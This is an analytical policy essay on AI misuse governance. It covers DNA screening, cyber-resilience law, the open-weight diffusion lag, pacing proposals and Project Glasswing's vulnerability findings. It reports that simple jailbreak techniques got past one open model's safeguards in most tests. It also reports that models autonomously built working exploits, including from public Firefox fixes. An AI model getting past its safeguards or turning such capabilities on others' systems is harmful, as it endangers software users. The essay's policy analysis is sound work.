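In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) suggests making customers do some of the enforcement. Developers would register their frontier models and confidentially tell the government how much compute and data each one took, what tests they had run, and what they knew about its abilities. Businesses that bought a model, or a service based on one, would have to check that the model was registered or face a penalty, much as employers have to check that a new worker has permission to work. A foreign developer who refused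 to register would lose legitimate customers. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the model's registration and quickly stop commercial use.

This scheme puts a concentrated duty on developers and another duty on everyone who buys from them. It would be useful against a careless developer or a faulty model in wide commercial use, but it would not stop a criminal with a private copy, because he has no reason to consult the register.

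Intermediaries in biology have an advantage over all of these because they handle a physical product. A model can help design a pathogen, but somebody still has to make the DNA, and most people who need custom DNA order it from a specialist company. Many large suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, comparing each one with known dangerous sequences and checking who the customer is.

Under a condition the White House set on November 5, 2026, anyone with federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the policy puts responsibility on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design software.

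The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what certification involves. Suppliers must use software verified by the standards institute NIST to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. They must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse to print anything that a verified screener hasn't authorized. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

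Privately funded laboratories and individuals are outside it. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. This helps explain why major American suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also support mandatory screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, though it would cost their companies very little.

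Even a small gap in screening matters. If 98 of 100 suppliers screened reliably, an order sent to one at random would face screening 98% of the time, but someone looking for a weak supplier would need to find only one of the other two. About 34% of the world's suppliers are Chinese, so an American law would leave many places to look. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting that if foreign suppliers had to screen orders to sell to Americans, many might screen orders everywhere, without a treaty. Britain, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own rules.

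Screening also has to keep up with AI. NIST has warned that current tools could miss dangerous sequences that AI designs from scratch, because the tools look for similarities to known ones. But unlike duties on model hosts, screening should still be useful long after a capable open model appears.

### Makers and operators of exposed systems

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies the same idea to software. It covers most companies that sell software or connected devices in Europe, such as accounting programs or internet routers. They have to design products securely and repair flaws free of charge, normally for at least five years. If a company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to warn the authorities. The Act set this reporting duty to start on September 11, 2026 and most other duties to start on December 11, 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5%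 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this depends on whether the attacker found the flaw with Atlas's model, Wren's model, or no AI at all, so regulators don't have to know who has downloaded which weights. Manufacturers bear the cost and presumably pass much of it on to their customers. AI developers who sell high-risk systems will avoid some duplication, because meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of the AI Act.

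The Act is weakest on equipment that is already installed. A product sold before December 2027 is exempt from the repair duties unless its manufacturer substantially modifies it, although the reporting duty still applies. That leaves out much of the old industrial machinery that Toner worries about. The Act also can't make a water utility install the fixes it requires manufacturers to offer. A separate EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires many hospitals, utilities and other essential services to manage their security risks, but leaves them considerable discretion over how. Fines are a poor way to help a small utility that can't afford an engineer, so duties on operators probably have to come with money or tools.

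### Whether the approaches compete

Rules on frontier developers affect *F*, the date of the warning, and sometimes *W*, the date of wide availability. Duties on software makers and operators shorten *R*, the time defenders need. In the earlier example where costs fall tenfold a year, a six-month delay still left people exposed for six months. A law that made operators finish their repairs a year sooner would leave no exposure, even without the delay.

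The law would also still apply when models gain the next ability. An organisation that has learned to install fixes within a week will do so whichever model finds the flaw, whereas a delay in publishing one model has to be secured again for its successor. DNA screening similarly applies whichever model a customer has used. Preparation time is valuable largely because people can use it to get such defences working, so the defences complement rules on the leading developers.

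But broader obligations take a long time to set up. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, more than three years before its main duties apply. American screening will have taken nearly two and a half years to come into full force after the executive order that called for it. If a government starts drafting only after a frontier developer warns of an ability, the rules will probably come too late for that ability. The duties need to be in place before the warning, so that operators can learn from it what to repair and suppliers can learn what to look for.

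Bernardi and colleagues compare the two approaches with climate policy, in which governments cut emissions and also adapt to the warming that happens anyway. They also argue that if society does not adapt, restricting open models is the main way to avoid unacceptable harm from them. Supporters of open models should therefore be interested in better defences, which make it safer to leave the models unrestricted. Anthropic's June 2026 framework also combines the two approaches, with duties on frontier developers and measures to help society withstand biological and cyber threats.

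Broader obligations do compete for officials' time. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to concentrate on the leading developers partly because few people in government understand advanced AI, and a broad law would spread them thinly. The EU's AI Office, for example, already supervised general-purpose models when the July regulation also put it in charge of many systems that companies build on their own models, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The regulation urges the Commission to give the office enough permanent experts, but leaves staffing levels to the normal budget process. CEPS wants the same office to test models for hacking ability itself, instead of relying on what developers report. Its experts can't do that testing while they are supervising AI in search engines.

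The conflict is milder when the work needs different people. Lawyers in Colorado who handle complaints about rejected loans would not otherwise be testing whether AI models can help people with pathogens. But in Washington, much of the work could fall to one department. The main frontier bills would each put a regulator in the Commerce Department, and the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would have the same department write binding rules on DNA synthesis.

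Legislative time is also scarce, and negotiation takes up more of it than debate in the chamber. Colorado's replacement law went from introduction to signature in 13 days, but only after years of negotiation. A contested bill can occupy the same sponsors, staff and lobbyists for several sessions, leaving them less time for other work.

This is a reason to pass the easier measures separately. The DNA screening bills have sponsors from both parties and the support of many of the companies that would pay for the screening. They will expire with the current Congress in January, and the next Congress will also have the frontier bills to debate. If sponsors attached screening to a frontier bill, a dispute over who should regulate OpenAI could delay a screening rule that OpenAI already supports.

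## How long the interval lasts, and how much of it rules create

Rules that strengthen defences take years to come into force, so when a new ability appears, defenders mostly depend on the time before anyone can download an equivalent. Researchers usually measure this as the diffusion lag, the time between a leading developer first showing an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Estimates from 2026 range from four to eight months. Hacking provides a real case to compare with these estimates. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build working attacks on software by itself, and in August the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.ai) released GLM-5.3.

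### Measurements before August 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison in July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job and little security knowledge, and the hardest usually need an expert with ten years' experience. Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

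AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, with nobody defending it. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leader in hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

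AISI concluded from these tests that the best open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. The open models were also cheaper to run. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. Attackers who wait a few months for an open model can therefore afford more attempts.

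The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart within the standards institute NIST, tested DeepSeek's model in April. It put the model's overall ability about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the model was only five months behind.

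In 2026, Epoch AI estimated the gap on cyber tasks at six to seven months. It estimated the gap in general ability between Chinese and American models at about seven months on average.

### What GLM-5.3 could do

At the end of July, the best open-weight model still looked far from Mythos Preview's level. AISI and CAISI had jointly tested Moonshot's new Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards writing working code to exploit 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels.

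GLM-5.3 came out within weeks and did much better. In Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 of 410 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the test can't show which model is better.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on 100 random tasks from an in-house benchmark. The model took full control of the target program in 4% of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did not succeed at any. In a more realistic trial, researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in widely used software. It found several in a browser and combined them into a working attack. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from publicly known flaws. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of computing and 20 minutes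 of a person's attention, and cost $20.40.

The new model also had weak protection against misuse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but they never worked against Claude models with safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so CAISI's separate assessment of September 17 is useful. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, which supports Anthropic's view that it was a big advance but doesn't show that it equals Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview had fully completed another of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, when every other model had failed each time. If GLM-5.3 could do that too, it would be stronger evidence that the two are equals than a similar score on one benchmark.

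### Four months or seven?

Mythos Preview's announcement and GLM-5.3's release were four to five months apart, shorter than Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months. Much of the difference may come from the starting date. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of the company's safety promises. The interval could therefore reasonably be counted from at least three dates.

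| Start of the interval | Time until GLM-5.3's release in August |
|---|---|
| February, when Anthropic began holding Mythos back | About six months |
| April, when it announced Mythos Preview and gave it to vetted users | Four to five months |
| June, when it stopped holding Mythos back | About two months |

February is the right date for comparing the developers' technical ability, though Zhipu presumably also had its model for some time before releasing it. April matters more for most defenders, because they could hardly prepare for an ability they had not heard of. The end date is also uncertain by a couple of weeks because, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

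Epoch AI's general estimate uses public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this understates the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. To correct for this, it adds about two months, a personal estimate.

A benchmark that is too easy can also make a follower seem to have caught up when it hasn't. Many of the tests that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. When Epoch AI added harder benchmarks such as ExploitBench, it found that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits.

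AISI's method is also backward-looking. It takes the best open model of the day and finds the age of the closed model it matches. Defenders want to know how long it will be until an open model matches today's best closed one. The two numbers agree if progress is steady, but they can differ greatly just after the leader makes a big jump. In July the best open models matched closed ones from four to seven months earlier but, as AISI acknowledged, that result could not show when an open model would match Mythos Preview.

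### What the spring's evidence implied

In April, Anthropic expected the ability to spread to other models "eventually", as Fasano and colleagues put it in September. In June, CEPS said in the title of a commentary that regulators had six months, and GLM-5.3 appeared about two months later. In August, Scott Alexander reported an industry forecast that still allowed for up to a year.

Measured lags gave a rough way to estimate the date. Someone could have added them to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

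| Evidence | Implied arrival of an open equivalent |
|---|---|
| AISI's lag for 2025 models, six to ten months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| CAISI's overall lag for DeepSeek's model, eight months | December 2026 |
| AISI's July estimate, four to seven months | August to November 2026 |
| Epoch AI's cyber lag plus Mythos Preview's lead over the trend, 13 to 14 months | May to June 2027 |

The last row needs some explanation. Epoch AI calculated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the open models had kept to the old trend, they would have needed those seven months on top of the usual six or seven to catch up. They evidently moved faster, since GLM-5.3 arrived at the early end of AISI's July range and before every other date in the table.

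One case doesn't establish a new trend, and by August Anthropic had newer models than Mythos Preview. But a defender who had planned around the 2025 lag would have been at least two months late. Planning for the short end of the range is therefore sensible, particularly after a big jump, when defenders may assume that followers will need longer than usual.

### Where the lag comes from

A lag of six months does not mean that rules gained defenders six months, because most of the lag would exist anyway.

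According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress found that the top American laboratories have access to about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation. That leaves a lag of about 6.5 months, close to the one Epoch AI observes. The evidence on distillation is thin, so the close match may be partly luck.

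The observed lag thus reflects both a large advantage in chips and a large amount of copying, neither of which results from laws like SB 53. Company decisions also affected the interval in 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to vetted defenders first, and Zhipu waited two weeks before publishing its weights. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two newer models temporarily, but GLM-5.3 still came out in August.

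Export controls on chips are the rules most likely to have lengthened the lag. A rough calculation suggests how much they might contribute. Going from equal compute to a 16-fold advantage takes four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount to the lead, it is worth

13 / 4 = 3.25 months.

If the controls have halved Chinese laboratories' compute from what it would otherwise be, they account for about three of the 13 months, before accounting for distillation. Nobody knows whether they have, because some chips are smuggled and Chinese firms rent others abroad. The controls also bind chip sellers, and a law on frontier developers would not replace them.

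### Delaying release

Holding a finished model back might delay its followers, because they learn from released models. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. Followers can distil a released model. They can also adopt methods that someone else has already tested, or wait a few months and buy the same training data at a fraction of the price. If drafting saves Chinese laboratories six months and American companies hold their models back for an extra six, the followers lose about six months of new models to learn from.

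By the Institute for Progress's figures, release delays could lengthen the lag by at most about 6.5 months. At that point, followers would be getting nothing from the leaders and relying entirely on their own computing power. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting behind the leaders saves followers slightly more time than this, since it includes more than distillation.

Whether a delay gives defenders more time to prepare depends on when they hear about the model. If a rule delays release by *d* months and delays followers by a share *s* of that time, the date of wide availability, *W*, comes *s* × *d* months later. If the developer warns defenders as soon as the model is finished, *F* does not change and they gain *s* × *d* months. If it says nothing until release, *F* comes *d* months later, and preparation time changes by *s* × *d* − *d*, which is never positive.

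| Effect of a three-month delay on followers | Warning when the model is finished | Warning only at release |
|---|---|---|
| None (*s* = 0) | No change | Three months lost |
| Half the delay (*s* = 0.5) | 1.5 months gained | 1.5 months lost |
| The full delay (*s* = 1) | Three months gained | No change |

A secret delay can therefore leave most defenders worse off, except those who can use the model while it is held back. Anthropic gave some defenders access to Mythos Preview from April, but it apparently had the model in February. If the model could already build complete exploits then, a duty to report that immediately would have given the other defenders about two more months to prepare, a large gain over the four or five they had.

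A developer could meet the reporting duty in the July FRONTIER Act on the day of deployment. To give defenders more time, a reporting duty would have to start when the developer gets the test result, with a confidential report to the government if publishing the details would help attackers.

### Copying and theft

If distillation saves followers 6.5 months, stopping it completely would roughly double their lag. To make distillation harder, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

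Those numbers are impressive, but people can get around the new measures, as Anthropic expects. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of Chinese "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary.

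Hiding the reasoning also helps less with programming. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's machine, the customer can see what it did, and a student model can learn from those actions. The student's developer can then check the resulting code by running it. Building exploits is a kind of programming, so this protection may be weakest where cyber defenders most need it. The campaigns have also grown. One that ChinaTalk attributes to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. That is more than nine times the total for the campaigns that Anthropic had reported in February.

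Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench suggest that copying has limits, and The Decoder raises distillation as a possible explanation. A model trained on another model's ordinary outputs may pick up general coding skill but not the hardest exploit techniques, because the original's safeguards would tend to keep those out of its answers. But GLM-5.3 somehow overcame that weakness within weeks.

Distillation is a good reason for a rule that binds all the leading developers. If only Anthropic protects its models, a distiller can switch to another company's model that is nearly as good. A common standard would make switching harder, and only a few companies would have to meet it. The standard would have to include identity checks good enough to catch resellers, which would inconvenience legitimate customers.

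Theft is harder to include in an average. If nobody steals a model, better security does not change the lag at all. If someone does, and publishes it, the remaining preparation time disappears. Suppose defenders expect six months, and better security cuts the chance of such a theft on the first day from 20% to 5%. The expected gain is

(0.20 − 0.05) × 6 = 0.9 months.

The thief might also keep the model private, so that one very capable attacker has it while most others still wait. Security rules are therefore best seen as protecting an interval that already exists. They also make the other measures more useful, because holding back a model achieves little once someone has stolen it.

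### Slowing the leaders down

All of these measures apply to existing models, whereas Amodei's essays on pacing are about how fast companies develop new ones. In the first, from September, he hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier development needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On November 30 Amodei followed with a second essay and a plan for Anthropic to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment.

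WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping, so six weeks of work now produces about as much improvement as twelve did then.

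The effect on dangerous capabilities looks much smaller. In a computer model of how AI might accelerate its own development, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, delaying the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

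The estimate is so low because it assumes that the company's other research continues. During the six weeks, staff can still run experiments, improve their existing models and use them to design better ones. The training run starts later, perhaps with better methods, and the company makes up most of the lost time.

Amodei's other proposal is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly better model, or longer if a regulator decided, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Lifland's estimates and those in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which come from the same computer model, suggest that a waiting period would cause a longer delay than a single late training run.

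| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run, with other research continuing | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

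A waiting period achieves more because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up. Its effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges. They also rest on generous assumptions, including that the 60- to 90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The computer model also depends on a particular account of how AI speeds up research. If AI speeds up research less than expected, preventing companies from using their newest AI model would matter less. The exact numbers deserve little confidence, but the comparison between the measures is more reliable. A company that postpones one activity and continues the rest will lose much less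 time than the length of the postponement.

### One company or all of them

The two to three days also concern one company's training run, and its rivals have made no such promise. Suppose a company is ahead of its nearest rival by *ℓ* months and delays an ability by *d* months. If the rival carries on as before, the world sees the ability later by

min(*d*, *ℓ*),

meaning whichever is smaller. A company that is two months ahead and waits three months delays the ability by two, and then its rival has it. A rule binding all the American leaders would delay it by the full three.

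Fudan University summarises a proposal for a joint pause that makes the same point, that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially and does not achieve its wider safety aims. In July, employees of the leading companies signed an open letter on pacing, and Amodei signed too, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. In September, Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than occasional decisions by individual companies.

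The same formula applies to the American companies as a group, which Amodei estimates are 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, delaying all the American companies by longer than that would put a Chinese developer in front. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have less to draft from. It estimates that without any drafting they would be 13 to 14 months behind, and concludes that the United States could regulate alone without losing its lead. By the rough arithmetic above, American laboratories that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months of that lead.

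Lifland agrees that the leaders should slow down but doubts that this would be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so governments would need an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei's second essay supports three bills to hold China back, including one on chip security.

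If a rule slows the leaders' training but not the followers', defenders against misuse have less time between an ability's first appearance and its appearance in an open model. Suppose the lag is six months and the rule delays the leaders by three. Defenders who start work when they see the leader's model then have three months. If the followers slow down equally, defenders still have six months, starting later. Slower training lengthens the interval only for defenders who start earlier because of a forecast. It makes more sense as a way to gain time for alignment research, which is how Amodei defends it.

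### Checking that anyone has slowed down

Tech Trenches asks how outsiders could know that Anthropic's November delay happened, since they never saw the original date and won't see the training start. The company had already told investors in October that it was putting off a training run for more than a month to protect its weights better. Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule probably changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume training. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because it exempts safety research and lets the company decide what qualifies.

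Outside evaluators with access to internal records could check both, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them. Mowshowitz says the companies don't show evaluators everything an employee would see, because they have trade secrets to protect. A law could specify what evaluators are entitled to see and apply to companies that would never volunteer.

Regulators would also need something measurable to limit. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Developers would agree not to train models with perplexity below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as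 a pacing proposal*, think this would help, but less than other forms of pacing. Companies could game the measure, and Pachocki acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and misses progress made after pretraining. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies spend on AI research. Such a cap would at least cover the experiments that continued during Anthropic's six weeks.

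## What defenders did after April 2026

The argument's last premise is that defenders will use the time they get. The best test of this so far is the four to five months between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3. The warning was public, some defenders had access to the model, and an open-weight model with similar abilities followed.

### Early access as a company choice

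On April 7, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave vetted defenders early access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

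The aim was to repair widely used software before attackers had a similar model. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had fixed both by the day of the announcement. Anthropic warned that defending the world's software might take years and AI would advance substantially within months.

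OpenAI had a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. It gave qualifying defenders tiered access to a special model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and OpenAI favoured wider distribution than Anthropic did (Ee and Kraprayoon 2026, *Beyond Glasswing*). When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in the summer, it limited the model's strongest defensive functions to programme members (SC Media, *More Mythos-like models are coming*). GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so by July a second company had Mythos-level ability and had also chosen to restrict it.

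No law required either programme. If OpenAI had given everyone the unrestricted version of GPT-5.6, attackers might have had the ability in July instead of August. A rule binding all the leading developers would have removed that risk, but here it would have protected only about a month of preparation time.

### Ten thousand flaws and far fewer known repairs

Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software by May 22, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The web infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148.

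Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed, but one partner, Palo Alto Networks, put more than five times the usual number of patches into its latest release.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. This work is easier to follow because the company publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026) shared the May totals with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals, which include flaws found by other Claude models.

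| Open-source scans | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. In May, Anthropic attributed the low share partly to timing, because maintainers normally get 90 days before the finder of a flaw publishes the details, and most of the reports were newer than that. Timing no longer explains the lack of patches for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch in November.

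Some of the reports don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without outside review, and it warns that these may include false alarms. Maintainers also decide not to fix some real bugs, and fix others without announcing it. Even so, maintainers received about 149 reports a week between May and November, while Anthropic counted about 23 new patches a week.

A patch also protects nobody until people install it. Anthropic acknowledges this but has no figures on installation, so for most of these flaws nobody outside the affected projects can say how many users became safer before GLM-5.3 came out.

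### Where the work piled up

After a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to check it. Anthropic hired six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November they had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94% of those they reviewed. But only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers by this route, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report more.

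Skipping the review passes the work on to maintainers, who were already sorting through many worthless bug reports written with AI. Their load was growing before Mythos was known outside Anthropic's circle. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), vulnerability reports across GitHub rose fourfold in the first three months of the year, compared with the previous 90 days.

Maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write a patch. For a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, this took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used the less capable Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times the known open-source total in November. Those flaws may have been less serious, but the comparison suggests that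 having paid staff with authority over the code mattered more than having the best model.

Testing takes longer because a bad patch can do as much damage as an attack. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world in 2024. Developers check that a patch doesn't conflict with anything else, and administrators check again on their own systems while trying to keep them running. So far, AI has sped up testing much less than it has sped up finding flaws.

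Fixing one flaw may also require many separate releases. Brotli, for instance, is compression software that other programs include in their own code. After its developers fixed a serious flaw in October, Amazon's cloud division and the makers of Node.js and .NET, two platforms for running applications, had to issue their own updates. Flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, caused the same problem that month. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. A week after PHP's developers released the fix, the centre was still investigating 354 of these products.

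Finally, users have to install the update, and there are more updates than before. Ullrich (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, counted 622 flaws in that month's release, plus 427 in the browser code that Microsoft takes from Google's Chromium project. Even experts make mistakes under this pressure. Hacktron reports that the Alpine Linux project upgraded the GitLab server that holds its source code to a version slightly older than the one with the fix. The next upgrade also left a flaw open, because GitLab had put the fix for it only in its official packages and Alpine was using a different package.

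### What the sceptics found

Anthropic chose the flaws to report, rated most of them with its own model and published the totals, so outside checks matter. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the records when the project was almost five months old. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Somebody else had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

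Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability information and so competes for the same customers' attention. But the severity comparison in the ledger, which anyone can check, suggests that the early headline figures for serious flaws were too high.

Garrity also recounts the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl. Of Mythos's five findings for curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. One in five is far below the 94% of findings that Anthropic's reviewers confirm, but one project is a small sample and the definitions differ. Anthropic counts a finding as valid if a reviewing firm can reproduce it, even if someone has already reported the flaw or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it.

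The security technologist Bruce Schneier was harsher in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. Details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them. As a compromise, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later compare with the full description. This can prove that Anthropic knew of a flaw by a certain date, but outsiders cannot tell whether the flaw was serious until the description comes out.

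Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence that it was better than at least Opus 4.6. But cheaper models do find many flaws. The security company Semgrep told SC Media that the open-weight GLM-5.2 beat Claude Code at finding one common type, at about $0.17 per flaw found. Semgrep's technology chief, Drew Dennison, said that Mythos differed from other models in its ability to turn a suspected flaw into a working attack, and that no open-weight model was close to doing this. His claim about open-weight models stopped being true in August with GLM-5.3.

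The sceptics have shown that Anthropic's figures overstate what Glasswing achieved in open-source software. They have said less about the partners' own products, where most of the repairs probably took place and the public data are worse.

### How quickly a published fix can become an attack

Publishing a fix for open-source software can also help attackers for a while, because they can study the fix to learn what was wrong and then target people who haven't received the update. This used to take considerable skill and time. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether GLM-5.3 could do it alone.

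Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Each let a malicious website read files on a visitor's computer. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on them.

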